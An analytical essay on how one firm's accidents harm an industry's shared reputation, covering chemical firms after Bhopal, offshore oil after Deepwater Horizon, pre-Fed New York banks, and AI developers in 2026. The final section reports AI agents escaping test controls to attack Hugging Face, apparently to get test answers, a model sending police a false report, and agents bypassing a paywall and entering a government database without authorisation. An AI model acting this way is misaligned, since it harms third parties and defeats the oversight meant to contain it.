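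Barnett and King's model explains only 1 to 2% of the variation in abnormal returns. A low figure is to be expected, because share prices move for many reasons in any week and an accident elsewhere is a minor one. A small effect can still be real if it appears often enough. However, the study's 30,751 observations came from only 92 accidents, and chemical shares tend to move together, so 300 companies falling in the same week do not provide 300 separate pieces of evidence about an accident.

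The model's design also makes it hard to attribute the fall in losses after 1989 to Responsible Care. The model assumes that companies in the same line of business as the one that had the accident do worse than other chemical companies by the same amount throughout, about 0.9 percentage points. Their loss disappears in the 1990s because returns in the days after accidents are about one point higher for all chemical companies, including those in unrelated lines. Taken literally, the figures imply that companies in unrelated lines gained about 0.8% in the five days after another company's accident. Responsible Care might have prevented a loss, but it is hard to see why it would have produced a gain. Something else may have lifted chemical shares, and the model's estimate of the programme's effect would include that rise too.

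The comparison between members and non-members is better evidence, because a change across the whole industry should have affected accidents at both. The difference also remained when Barnett and King controlled for differences between years. But the figures imply that only about four of the accidents before 1990 happened at non-members, so this comparison also has a weak baseline.

Other things changed at about the same time. Companies had begun to publish their toxic emissions under the 1986 law, so outsiders knew more about chemical plants whether or not the owners belonged to the programme. In 1990 Congress amended the Clean Air Act and ordered new federal rules to prevent chemical accidents. Once investors knew that stricter regulation was coming, another accident gave them less additional reason to fear it. These changes would reduce spillovers even without Responsible Care, though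 they do not obviously explain why accidents at members became less damaging than those at non-members.

People may also have stopped thinking about Bhopal. Barnett and King tested this by adding the time since the disaster to their model. It had no significant effect, which counts against fading memory as the explanation. They also checked whether investors reacted differently when another accident had happened recently, and their main results held. The test for fading memory is not conclusive, because one version of the time measure is closely correlated with whether an accident happened before or after Bhopal, and there were too few early accidents to separate the two effects reliably.

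### Reassurance without safety

Barnett and King think the programme worked mainly through communication. Member companies gave thousands of plant tours, and the association spent millions of dollars on advertising. It also improved the emergency centre that connects fire crews and other responders with experts on the chemicals involved. After touring an Exxon plant in his city, one city manager said he no longer had his earlier fears. He still expected accidents but valued the company's openness.

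Barnett and King did not measure how much companies communicated, so this explanation is an inference from what the programme asked of members and from such testimony. It would explain how Responsible Care could protect the industry even though its members did not reduce pollution faster than other firms. The study measures the loss after an accident of a given severity, so if the programme prevented accidents or made them less serious, the results would leave out most of that benefit.

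The city manager may have been right to worry less. If people had exaggerated the danger after Bhopal, then showing them how a plant worked would have corrected a mistake and spared other companies undeserved losses. But a tour of a badly run plant can be just as reassuring, since visitors cannot easily tell whether its managers neglect repairs.

Reassurance also weakens companies' reason to police each other, as the publicity campaign did in the twenty-firm example. In the late 1980s, shareholders in a chemical company worth $1 billion would have lost about $11 million from an average accident at another company in the same line of business. If they expected one such accident a year, preventing it would have been worth up to $11 million a year to them. After 1989, on Barnett and King's estimates, preventing it would have been worth almost nothing. The company would still want to avoid its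 own accidents, because the programme did not significantly reduce the losses of the company at fault. But it would have much less reason to pay for inspections at other companies, confront a careless competitor or vote to expel one.

The history of Responsible Care fits this pattern but does not prove it. Reassurance had helped to limit doubts about the programme, and those doubts created the pressure for stricter rules. The association introduced outside audits only after critics had questioned the programme's value. Barnett and King add that new leaders reportedly disciplined some lax members, partly because research had suggested that the programme was not reducing pollution.

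Companies may still have feared another Bhopal. Barnett and King do not claim that the small losses they measured led the industry to create Responsible Care, and they believe fear of much larger accidents was part of the reason. Their study cannot show whether the programme would have protected other companies from a second disaster on that scale, because it left out the only accident of that size in the period. If the programme would not have protected them, members still had a strong financial interest in each other's safety, but ordinary accidents no longer reminded them of it.

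## Offshore oil after Deepwater Horizon: an attempt to copy INPO

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas burst out of a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon. Eleven workers died, and about 4.9 million barrels of oil escaped into the sea. BP was in charge of the well, but its contractors Transocean, which ran the rig, and Halliburton, which cemented the well, also made serious mistakes.

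The accident soon hurt BP's competitors too. The federal government imposed a moratorium on deepwater drilling in the Gulf, which stopped companies that had nothing to do with BP's well. According to the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE, 2025), the offshore safety regulator since 2011, companies started 247 wells in US federal waters in 2011 and 354 in 2012, after drilling had recovered. Insurers also raised their prices, by 15 to 25% in shallow water and up to 50% for deepwater rigs, according to early reports cited by the Oil Spill Commission.

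### "We would not have drilled the way they did"

On 15 June 2010 the heads of ExxonMobil, ConocoPhillips, Chevron and Shell appeared before a House subcommittee beside BP's top American executive. Congress was considering limits on new drilling, stricter rules and higher taxes, and the four executives tried to set their companies apart from BP. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gulf oil spill* (2010), Rex Tillerson of ExxonMobil called the accident "a dramatic departure from the industry norm" and said, "We would not have drilled the way they did."

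The companies' plans for dealing with a spill made this harder to believe. One contractor, the Response Group, had written the plans for all five, the Press Herald reported. The plans were practically identical. They mentioned walruses, which do not live in the Gulf, and gave contact details for experts who had died long before, as Senator Ed Markey's office recorded in *Waxman, Markey, Stupak Question Oil Companies on Spill Response Plans* (2010). Tillerson conceded that the industry was "not well equipped" to handle a major spill, according to Courthouse News.

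A company could have drilled more carefully than BP and still been unable to stop a leak. But Congress could not easily check how Exxon would have drilled BP's well, while anyone could compare the five companies' spill response plans.

According to Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*, the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's main trade association, objected that a single incident should not cast doubt on the whole industry. The Oil Spill Commission had good reasons to disagree. Halliburton and its affiliates had worked on most of the world's producing deepwater wells, so other oil companies relied on the same contractor. Between 1996 and 2009, companies in the Gulf reported 79 losses of well control, which are uncontrolled flows of oil or gas from a well. From 2004 to 2009, the death rate per hour worked was more than four times higher in US waters than in European ones, though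 many of the same companies worked in both. This suggests the problem lay partly in how the industry worked in the United States.

### The proposed safety institute

In January 2011 the Oil Spill Commission recommended that the industry create a safety institute modelled on INPO. The institute's staff and experts on loan from oil companies would audit each company, starting with the riskiest operations. Companies could report their scores to their directors and insurers. The government manages the offshore oilfields on the public's behalf, so it could require companies to join before letting them drill.

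The panel also saw reasons the model might not transfer. Nuclear plants stay in one place and use a small number of designs, while drilling rigs move between places with different geology and use changing technology. But the panel noted that there were about as many exploratory rigs in federal waters as nuclear sites, so an institute could begin with those rigs.

Commercial secrecy was a more serious obstacle. An inspector borrowed from a competitor might learn something valuable about a company's drilling methods, a problem that hardly arose between utilities with local monopolies. Michael Bromwich, then head of the offshore regulator, warned that companies might be reluctant to share such information. Executives also wanted assurances that nobody would use their cooperation on safety as evidence that they had broken antitrust law. The Oil & Gas Journal, a trade publication, wrote that regulated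 utilities had less to fear from antitrust law, but that self-policing was still worth considering.

The industry was also more fragmented, ranging from global oil companies to small independent producers. This difference may matter less than it seems, because nuclear utilities had kept to themselves until Three Mile Island gave them a reason to cooperate.

The panel's firmest condition was that the institute must be separate from API. Unlike INPO, which does not lobby, API both wrote the industry's safety standards and lobbied against regulation. The two roles conflicted because the government often turned API's standards into law. One industry representative told the panel that the standards had come to represent the "lowest common denominator", meaning that almost every company could already meet them.

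### What the industry built

The industry moved fastest on containing leaks. In July 2010 ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell founded the Marine Well Containment Company and committed $1 billion to it. BP later said it would join. The new company planned equipment that could start moving within 24 hours and collect up to 100,000 barrels a day from a blown-out well. Many smaller producers preferred a cheaper system from Helix Energy Solutions, a contractor that had helped contain BP's leak.

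Oil companies could agree on shared containment equipment without inspecting each other or revealing how they drilled. Free riders were also less of a problem, because a company that did not join had to pay for access to the equipment. Unlike an advertising campaign, containment can reduce the harm to the public as well as the blame, though it does not prevent blowouts.

The Oil Spill Commission worried that the industry was preparing only for a repeat of Deepwater Horizon. Neither containment system could have handled the 1979 Ixtoc spill off Mexico, in which the rig collapsed on top of the well. Claims Journal reported that Marcia McNutt, president of the National Academy of Sciences, still had a similar concern thirteen years after the blowout.

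API created the Center for Offshore Safety in 2011 and kept it inside API despite the panel's advice. The Center publishes guidance, collects data on its members' accidents and accredits the firms that audit offshore companies. In 2016 the National Academies' *Beyond Compliance* called the Center a good start but recommended an independent body, with membership considered in judging whether a company was fit to work offshore. In the Oil & Gas Journal's *Center's director responds to NAS report on improving offshore safety* (2016), the director, Charlie Williams, replied, "We'd love for everybody to be a member", and added that non-members could use the Center's methods too. Sharing them helps spread good practice but gives companies less reason to join.

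The Center has since cut its fee to a nominal amount, which has attracted smaller companies. It remains part of API, but on the technical side, which API runs separately from its lobbying. One advantage of this arrangement, according to the National Academies' *Changes in Offshore Safety Since 2010* (2023), is that the Center does not have to pay for its own administration and can spend more on safety.

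### What the government required

In October 2010 the government required every company operating wells or platforms in federal waters to have a safety and environmental management system. This is a set of documented procedures for tasks such as identifying hazards, training workers, maintaining equipment and investigating accidents. API had published a voluntary standard for such systems in 1993 but led the opposition when the regulator tried to make them compulsory. Many of the companies already worked under comparable rules in the North Sea.

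A later rule required accredited auditors from outside the company to check each system. In 2012, a National Academies committee had recommended that companies use their own trained auditors, as long as they did not work at the facility being audited, because it thought managers would be more likely to act on findings they regarded as their own. BSEE chose outsiders, presumably because the public would trust them more. The result mixes self-regulation with law, since API wrote the original standard, the government made it compulsory and the Center accredits the auditors.

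| | INPO | Center for Offshore Safety | Government rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Every US nuclear utility | Companies that choose to join | Every operator, but contractors only indirectly |
| Who inspects | INPO staff and employees of other utilities | Outside firms that the Center accredits | The same outside firms, and sometimes BSEE |
| Who sees the results | Utility chief executives, site managers and the insurer | The public sees combined figures without company names | The operator and BSEE, with general findings made public |
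| What a poor performer faces | Questions from peers, higher premiums and possible referral to the regulator | Nothing that prevents it from drilling | A plan to correct the faults, and enforcement by BSEE |

The Center's members accounted for about 60% of production in federal waters in 2023 and 78% of hours worked in 2024, the latter according to Bud's Offshore Energy, a specialist blog. But only two drilling contractors belonged, and Transocean, which ran the Deepwater Horizon, was not a member. If a company outside the Center caused an accident, the public would probably still blame the industry.

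The rule has a similar gap. Contractors do at least 80% of offshore work, but BSEE can require a management system only from the operator that hires them, and the operator must make sure that its contractors' employees are competent. North Sea regulators, by contrast, can deal with contractors directly. According to the National Academies' *Summary of Chapter Conclusions* (2023), the relationship between operators and contractors, which failed on BP's well, remains a concern.

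Auditors examine an offshore company's management system, as the chemical industry's auditors do, and the company must send BSEE a plan for correcting any faults. The plan does not have to address the underlying causes of those faults, whereas INPO spent three years arguing that the company's management was the underlying cause of the problems at Peach Bottom. Chief executives in the offshore industry also do not have to explain a bad grade to a room of competitors.

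Offshore oil also lacks an insurer like the one that keeps utilities in INPO. Federal law capped an offshore operator's liability for damages at $75 million, excluding clean-up costs and cases such as gross negligence. After the blowout, Congress considered raising the cap to as much as $10 billion, but the proposal stalled because small producers feared they could not afford the insurance premiums. Unlike reactor owners, oil companies do not have to contribute to the damages from each other's accidents. The moratorium had made a competitor's accident very expensive for oil companies, but it was temporary. The government did not make membership of the Center a condition of drilling, which could have kept up the pressure.

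The offshore industry also has trouble learning from minor incidents. SafeOCS, a confidential reporting scheme funded by BSEE, receives voluntary data from companies that account for 92% of production. But workers rarely report to it directly, while the aviation scheme it copied receives about 100,000 reports a year. Unlike aviation workers, offshore workers have no legal protection if they report their own mistakes. INPO's defenders say candour depends on confidentiality, but the offshore scheme suggests that confidentiality is not enough if workers still fear punishment.

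### The safety record since 2010

Serious injuries have become less common, though not steadily. In 2011 there were 0.43 injuries and illnesses that kept workers from their normal duties for every 200,000 hours worked, which is about what 100 full-time workers work in a year. The rate had fallen to 0.27 by 2015. The corrected rate in BSEE's *2020 2025 Performance Measures Data Table* (2026) was 0.32 for 2024 and 0.22 for 2025. Companies report these figures themselves, and some included Covid-19 cases from 2020 to 2022.

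Injury rates are a poor measure of disaster risk. BP reported before the blowout that it had cut injuries and spills by about 75% since 1999, and its recent drilling record in the Gulf was reportedly excellent. Losses of well control are more relevant because they can lead to a blowout like BP's. They fell from an average of 5.6 a year in the Gulf in 1996–2009 to 3.0 a year in all federal waters in 2011–2024. But companies drilled much less in the later years, so the rate per hour worked on wells is a better measure.

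| Period | Losses of well control | Hours worked on wells | Losses per 10 million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–2015 | 22 | 265 million | 0.8 |
| 2016–2020 | 6 | 132 million | 0.5 |
| 2021–2024 | 14 | 87 million | 1.6 |

The rate fell and then rose to about twice its original level, which is hard to reconcile with a lasting improvement in well safety. But the numbers are small and vary greatly from year to year, with five losses in 2023 and none in 2024. The National Academies' *Available Empirical Indicators of Offshore Industry Risk Profile* (2023) also lists a rise in the number of fires after 2017. BSEE attributes the rise partly to minor electrical and kitchen fires, and it had clarified that companies should report signs as slight as soot or a smell.

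US waters have not had another spill on the scale of Deepwater Horizon. This is weak evidence that the reforms worked, because even before them the world's offshore industry had gone twenty years between major disasters, from 1989 to 2009.

### Who deserves the credit

The rule probably did more to change how companies manage safety. A voluntary standard had existed for 17 years without being fully adopted, but after 2010 every operator had to have a safety management system. The National Academies called the requirement potentially the most significant safety reform after the blowout. Ten years later, audits showed that companies were using their systems better, but some companies were still much more committed than others.

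The Center probably helped by accrediting auditors and explaining what a good system looks like, but nobody has shown that it had a separate effect on safety. Because many companies have stayed out, researchers could in principle compare members with non-members, which they cannot do with INPO. But BSEE does not publish its safety profiles of individual companies, and the Center publishes its members' data without names.

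The Center's figures are too incomplete to settle the matter. Bud's Offshore Energy calculated that the Center's reports included only 3 of 12 occupational deaths in 2020–2024. Some of the missing deaths happened at companies outside the Center, but at least one happened during work for a member. BSEE's table lists more occupational deaths for the same years, 17 in total.

Neither the Center nor the rule has been shown to have made blowouts less likely. The National Academies judged that the reforms together had reduced the risk of a major accident, but this was expert opinion because the data were not good enough to measure it. Other changes may also have helped, including new well-control rules in 2016 and the permanent closure of more than 1,800 older wells.

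The reforms that the review praised included the creation of BSEE as a regulator concerned only with safety. In July 2026 the Interior Department merged BSEE with the bureau that leases the seabed to oil companies, forming the Marine Minerals Administration. The new agency has BSEE's powers over the compulsory audits, but it also handles leasing.

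## New York banks before deposit insurance: mutual policing and the firms left outside

Competing oil companies lost months of drilling after BP's blowout, but in nineteenth-century New York a rival's failure could ruin a sound bank within days. Banks lend out most of the money their customers deposit, yet promise to repay it on demand. Suppose a bank owes depositors 100 and holds 25 in cash and 90 in good loans. If frightened customers all want their money at once, the bank has to sell the loans quickly. If buyers pay only 80% of what the loans are worth, the bank has 97 and fails. The last customers in the queue lose money, so even someone who thinks the bank is sound has a reason to withdraw early.

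Ordinary depositors could not judge a bank's loans, so when one bank failed they doubted the others. Banks therefore had a reputation commons. Yue and Ingram argue that it was especially strong because the law restricted branches and each bank depended on a single city. From 1837 to 1862, when American banks were loosely regulated, the average bank lasted five years and about half failed. There was no central bank or deposit insurance to stop a run.

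### How a cheque exchange came to police banks

New York's banks first cooperated to save labour. Every morning each bank had to send a messenger to the others to collect on their cheques. In 1853, 52 banks founded the New York Clearing House Association, where clerks exchanged all the cheques in about ten minutes and each bank settled a single net balance. Gorton and Tallman (2016) explain in *How Did Pre-Fed Banking Panics End?* that this gave members another reason to watch each other, because on any day a bank that could not pay might owe them a large sum.

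Meanwhile, the public was losing its best source of information about banks. Before the Civil War, banks had issued their own paper money, and newspapers printed the discount at which each bank's notes traded. Cheques had no such market, and investors rarely traded bank shares.

The association admitted only banks that its members approved. It required members to keep high cash reserves and publish their loans, cash and deposits every week. Its committee of five bank presidents could examine a member's books at any time, demand extra security, and suspend or expel a bank that refused to follow its advice. Gorton and Tallman quote a writer in 1903 who thought that a bank leaving under such pressure might as well close.

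The examiners did not tell the public everything they found. In November 1881 the committee inspected the Tradesmen's National Bank after rumours about its condition and publicly certified it as "entirely sound", which calmed depositors at once. Five days later, according to its minutes, the committee told the bank's officers that it had found weak assets and imprudently large loans to the officers themselves, and warned that disaster would follow unless they reformed. Depositors got the same kind of reassurance as visitors to a chemical plant, but the bank's inspectors had seen the books and could punish the managers.

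In a panic the association also organised loans. A member short of cash took securities or customers' debts to a loan committee, which gave it certificates for up to 75% of their market value. The member paid other banks with the certificates at the daily clearing and kept its cash for depositors. It paid interest, usually 6 or 7%, to the banks that accepted them. Members had earlier tried pooling their cash, but that gave careful banks no reward for holding more. If a borrower failed, all the members shared the loss in proportion to their capital, much as reactor owners now share the cost of a large nuclear accident. When Chemical National refused to accept certificates, the association suspended it for three months.

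While certificates were in use, the association stopped publishing each bank's weekly figures and released only the total, so that depositors could no longer pick out the weakest bank, run on it, and move on to the next weakest. The total was less misleading than it might seem because the members now shared responsibility for the certificates, but a depositor in a weak bank still had no warning.

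### The panic of 1884

On 6 May 1884 the brokerage firm Grant and Ward collapsed and brought down the Marine National Bank, which had lent to it. The association examined the bank, announced that its assets were insufficient and let it fail. On 13 May the Second National Bank closed temporarily after news that someone had misappropriated $3.2 million. The next day a run closed the much more important Metropolitan National Bank, amid allegations of fraud.

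The members met that afternoon and voted unanimously to issue loan certificates. Examiners inspected the Metropolitan, reported that its capital was intact and recommended help, so it could reopen. The committee issued the first certificates on 15 May. By 6 June it had issued $24.9 million, according to the Yale New Bagehot Project's *United States*, a case study of the episode. Only 20 of the 63 members borrowed, and the Metropolitan took $7 million. On 24 May the association withheld individual banks' figures for a week.

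The panic stayed largely within New York, and the city's banks never stopped paying out cash. But the examiners had been too optimistic about the Metropolitan. Its deposits fell from $8.4 million on 10 May to $1.4 million on 7 June, and it went into liquidation later that year with more than $5 million of certificates outstanding, which it did not finish repaying until 1886. The association had turned a sudden collapse into a slow closure, which protected the many other members that had money in the bank. In June a committee of the association wrote that a panic "involuntarily compelled" each member to make common cause with the rest, and proposed an inquiry into whether all the members did business properly.

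Yue and Ingram report an earlier study with Luo, which estimated that membership in the association reduced a bank's failure rate by 56% after accounting for the kind of bank that joined. Failures also fell among all Manhattan commercial banks, members or not, compared with the years before 1853. This is less convincing evidence of the association's effect, because federal law imposed stricter standards on many banks from 1863. The association contained the panics of 1884 and 1890, but in those of 1873 and 1893 banks stopped paying out cash on demand.

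*Close but Not a Central Bank*, a Cleveland Fed working paper, is more sceptical. It points out that the association, unlike a central bank, could not create cash, and concludes that the association could not relieve panics effectively. Hoag, in *Clearinghouse loan certificates as interbank loans in the United States, 1860–1913*, similarly regards the certificates as loans between members. They could move cash to the bank that needed it most, but were of limited use if depositors everywhere wanted cash.

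### Why the trust companies were outside

Trust companies began by managing the money of wealthy families. By the late 1890s they were also competing with banks for deposits and loans, under looser rules. National banks had to hold cash equal to 25% of deposits and state banks 15%, while trust companies kept only 2 or 3% of their assets in cash, according to American Heritage. This let them lend more and pay depositors higher interest.

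Trust companies could not become full members of the association, but many used its services through a member bank. In 1903 the association required these companies to hold a 15% cash reserve. The rule would have made them safer, but it would also have removed much of their advantage over the banks that wrote it, and most gave up their link to the clearing house rather than comply. *The Failure of Private Regulation* (Yue, Luo and Ingram, 2013) quotes George Young, the president of one trust company, who complained in 1906 that power in the association had drifted into "a few strong hands".

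He had a point, because the association had raised its minimum capital requirement tenfold since 1853, and its manager later admitted that its policy was to accept only large banks. Its members fell from 90% of Manhattan's banks and trust companies at the start to less than 40% by 1907. After the trust companies left, they held more deposits in total than the member banks. There were alternatives to exclusion. A 1912 account of clearing houses in Chicago and St Louis, quoted by Gorton and Tallman, describes examiners who could enter any bank or trust company without notice.

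### Knickerbocker and the panic of 1907

On 16 October 1907 speculators led by Augustus Heinze failed in an attempt to corner the shares of United Copper. Depositors ran on banks connected with Heinze and his associate Charles Morse, including the Mercantile National Bank, a member of the association. By 18 October the association had examined the Mercantile, declared it solvent and voted to support it, on condition that all its directors resign. It also forced Heinze and Morse out of the banks they controlled, according to Federal Reserve History's *The Panic of 1907*. This stopped the runs on those banks.

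The same day, news broke that Charles Barney, president of the Knickerbocker Trust Company, was an associate of Morse. Customers began to withdraw their money from Knickerbocker, one of the largest trust companies in New York. It was linked to the clearing house through the National Bank of Commerce, which at first lent it cash. Late on 21 October that bank announced that it would no longer collect Knickerbocker's cheques, as USGenNet's *The Panic of 1907* recounts. A full run began the next morning, and Knickerbocker closed that day.

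Knickerbocker had asked the association for the kind of help the Mercantile had received. The committee refused because emergency loans were "limited to its own members". Knickerbocker was not one of the companies that had left the association in 1903. O'Reilly's *A Vote of No Confidence*, a chapter from a history of the panic, says that it had followed the association's reserve and reporting rules, and even counts it as a member, though the committee plainly did not. The financier J. P. Morgan had also assembled a team to examine troubled trust companies and lend to the solvent ones. The team spent half a day examining Knickerbocker's books, according to Liberty Street Economics (2016), a New York Fed blog, but made no loan.

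Ten banks and trust companies in the New York area failed between 22 and 25 October. Frydman and Hilt, in *The Panic of 1907*, found that depositors ran on some trust companies partly because they wrongly believed the companies were involved in the scandal. The association authorised loan certificates only on 26 October, four days after Knickerbocker closed, whereas in 1884 it had acted on the day the Metropolitan closed. By then the panic had spread from trust companies to the association's own members, and New York's banks stopped paying out cash on demand. Clearing houses in 73 cities partly suspended cash payments, and lending by New York's trust companies fell by more than a third, according to Sheng (2025). Morgan eventually locked a group of bankers in his library until they agreed to a rescue.

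The committee had a reason beyond spite to refuse help. Members had to hold idle cash in return for protection, and if the association rescued outsiders as well, nobody would have a reason to join. Refusing help was its main sanction against free riders, but this was safe only while outsiders were too small to bring members down with them. By 1907 they had grown large enough to do so, and the association had no inspectors inside the trust companies to warn it earlier or tell it which ones deserved a loan. It could discipline its members well and still fail, because the danger came from firms it had shut out. A planned standards body for AI would have the same weakness if important developers stayed outside.

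### Who was protected

Yue and colleagues tested whether exclusion endangered the members themselves. They followed all 240 banks and trust companies based in Manhattan between 1853 and 1913. Of these, 129 failed, including distressed banks that another bank absorbed. They weighted each bank according to how likely it was to join, so that members' greater size and strength would not distort the comparison.

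On average, 38% of the city's banks and trust companies were outside the association. When that share was 14 percentage points higher, a typical variation over the period, members' odds of failure were 2.5 times as high.

| Share of firms outside the association | Member's odds of failure, as a share of an outsider's |
|---|---|
| 10%, as in 1853 | 5% |
| 38%, the average | 28% |
| 58% | 100% |

On these figures, membership no longer gave any protection by 1907, when more than 60% of firms were outside. The exact point at which protection disappeared is uncertain, because the share of firms outside was that high only towards the end of the period. That share also rose over the decades, so the model may attribute to exclusion the effects of other changes, such as tougher competition. Yue and colleagues found, as their theory predicts, that members were in more danger when many outsiders had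 failed the year before, but this result passed only a lenient statistical test.

They attribute the exclusion to a small elite of banks. Over time, large banks became more likely to hold the presidency and seats on the ruling committee. Many members also shared directors, who could meet in private and coordinate. After 1885, when more members shared directors, failures rose among Manhattan's banks and trust companies as a whole, but the best-connected members became less likely to fail. Belonging to the same social clubs, where bankers met more openly, had no such clear effect.

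Yue and colleagues conclude that the elite misjudged its own interests, because the panic discredited the association. The elite did misjudge the association's interests, but the study's results suggest that the banks at its centre were fairly safe. If so, the people who decided whom to rescue had less to lose from a wrong decision than most of the members they represented.

### What replaced the association

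Earlier panics had not persuaded Congress to create a central bank. According to *Why Didn’t the United States Establish a Central Bank* (1999), one of the two main reasons this one did is that it struck mainly New York's trust companies. Bankers could no longer argue that their own association was enough when firms outside it held so much of the city's money. New York State raised trust companies' reserve requirements, and the association began to admit them after 1910. Congress created the Federal Reserve in 1913, and the Fed took over the association's role as regulator the following year.

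The Federal Reserve system also left some banks outside. National banks had to join, but state banks could stay out, and many did. Yue and colleagues cite this as one of the main reasons for the mass bank failures of the Great Depression. Congress then created federal deposit insurance, partly to bring the smaller state banks under federal regulation. Insured depositors also had much less reason to run on a sound bank when another failed.

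## AI developers in 2026: how far one company's incidents cost the others

It is hard to tell how much of the blame AI developers faced in the second half of 2026 spread from other companies and how much they had earned themselves. In July, AI systems belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into another company's computers, and other developers then reported incidents of their own. People who doubted the developers therefore had better grounds than the depositors who ran on some New York trust companies in 1907 because they wrongly believed the companies were involved in a scandal.

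The July incident began when OpenAI tested the cybersecurity skills of experimental models running as agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks with little human direction. OpenAI meant to keep them off the internet, but they got online and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to a court filing described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

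The direct damage was small. The agents accessed five customer datasets, but Hugging Face found no effect on the other models, datasets and applications its customers use. OpenAI said the incident did not affect its own customers' data or its services. Hugging Face concluded that the intrusion was an attempt to get the answers to the test. The attack was alarming because nobody had told the agents to carry it out. OpenAI called it a "warning shot" and said that highly capable agents could now get around technical controls and take dangerous actions by themselves, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

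### The same fault at several companies

OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July. Other developers then made similar disclosures, including its competitor Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a lawsuit by four nonprofit groups, lists later examples. An Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false report, which press coverage described as a tip about an unsolved murder. Another got past a paywall to reach the State of Georgia's vote-count data. OpenAI's agents tried to hack a university's digital library and gained unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database.

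Some of these incidents were much less serious than others. In September OpenAI disclosed that its models had unexpectedly interacted with American government websites, including those of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. The company said the models had reached only public information and had not compromised the systems. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the Hugging Face attack was still the most serious case the company had seen (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*).

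Incident counts are a poor guide to which company is the most careless. According to the state of California, OpenAI told its investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, though it had publicly disclosed only 27 such cases. As International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out, these are the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. A developer that searches its records thoroughly will find more incidents than a less thorough one. Lenox described the same difficulty for a company that publishes its pollution data when its competitors do not. A fair comparison would need an outsider to search every developer's records in the same way.

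The evidence is still good enough to conclude that OpenAI was not the only developer with the problem, so its competitors did not suffer only by association. Developers train similar models and give them similar tools, so a failure at one is evidence about the others.

Developers have more reason to police each other if one company's incidents bring scrutiny to the rest. If journalists and officials looked into Anthropic only because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, the attack harmed Anthropic, even though the faults they found were its own. If Anthropic's incidents would have become public anyway, preventing the attack would have helped Anthropic little, and its best course would have been to work on controlling its own models. Both are plausible, and the order of the disclosures does not show which is closer to the truth.

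### Whom the authorities blamed

Three of the five main American legal actions were against OpenAI alone. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) describes several of them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, acted more broadly.

| Action | Target | When it began | Main complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
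| Florida's lawsuit | OpenAI and Altman | June | ChatGPT harmed users, including children |
| FTC investigation | OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers | Before OpenAI's July disclosure | Possible harm to consumers |
| Eight states' lawsuits | OpenAI | October | ChatGPT coached users to harm themselves or others |
| Nonprofits' lawsuit | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX | 12 November | The companies cannot control a technology they admit is dangerous |
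| California's lawsuit | OpenAI | 16 November | Unsafe testing and misleading statements about safety |

The FTC's investigation is a less clear case of one company's accident bringing trouble to the rest than it first appears. The agency had taken its first steps before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, according to a person with knowledge of the inquiry cited by The Indian Express, though the attack may have sped the investigation up. The FTC also began with the two companies whose incidents were best known. It sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic in October and reportedly planned to approach others later, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

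Florida sued OpenAI before the attack, over different harms. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses the company of marketing ChatGPT to children while concealing serious risks. But in September, Florida asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. The eight states that sued in October over harm to users also wanted to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it could ensure that they shared human values. Concern about OpenAI thus spread from one kind of harm to another, but not necessarily to other companies.

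The nonprofits' lawsuit is the clearest example of blame directed at the whole industry. They call the five defendants the "Frontier AI Companies" and want a court to stop all of them from developing more advanced models. Apart from the Hugging Face attack, the four incidents in the complaint's opening paragraph involve OpenAI or Anthropic. Much of the argument against the group relies on what the companies' leaders have said about AI. The nonprofits cite an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that there is about a 25% chance of AI going very badly, and a remark by Elon Musk of SpaceX comparing AI development to "summoning the demon". They also quote a much milder remark by Meta's Mark Zuckerberg about "many important concerns", yet they say the defendants as a group assign intolerably high odds to disaster.

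After the Bhopal disaster, chemical companies that had already told investors more about their environmental affairs seem to have lost less market value. AI executives have been much more open about their technology's dangers, but critics have used their warnings in court against competitors who spoke more cautiously.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, blamed OpenAI alone, calling the attack the predictable result of a culture there that put growth and rapid development above safety. His office had said in the autumn that it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with the law (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026), but he sued only OpenAI. California also has a financial reason not to want the whole industry to stop. An August report found that the state had attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital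 in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. That money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus.

The fines in California's case could be trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. The state is seeking $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, so the total would be $400,000 if the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation. The total could be much larger if the court counted violations differently, such as by the number of customers OpenAI misled. The more serious threats are court orders that would make OpenAI change how it tests models and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

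### Why OpenAI says the problem is shared

After the Deepwater Horizon blowout, the heads of four oil companies told Congress that they would not have drilled as BP did. In 2026 OpenAI, the company that had the accident, stressed how much it had in common with its competitors. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said California appeared to "single out OpenAI over a challenge" that every major AI lab had identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He had already told Florida that OpenAI wanted policies for the entire AI industry, "not just one company".

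A company in trouble benefits when outsiders blame its whole industry, because its own conduct looks more normal and any new rules burden its competitors too. A reputation commons therefore helps careless firms and harms careful ones, which gives careless firms a reason to preserve it.

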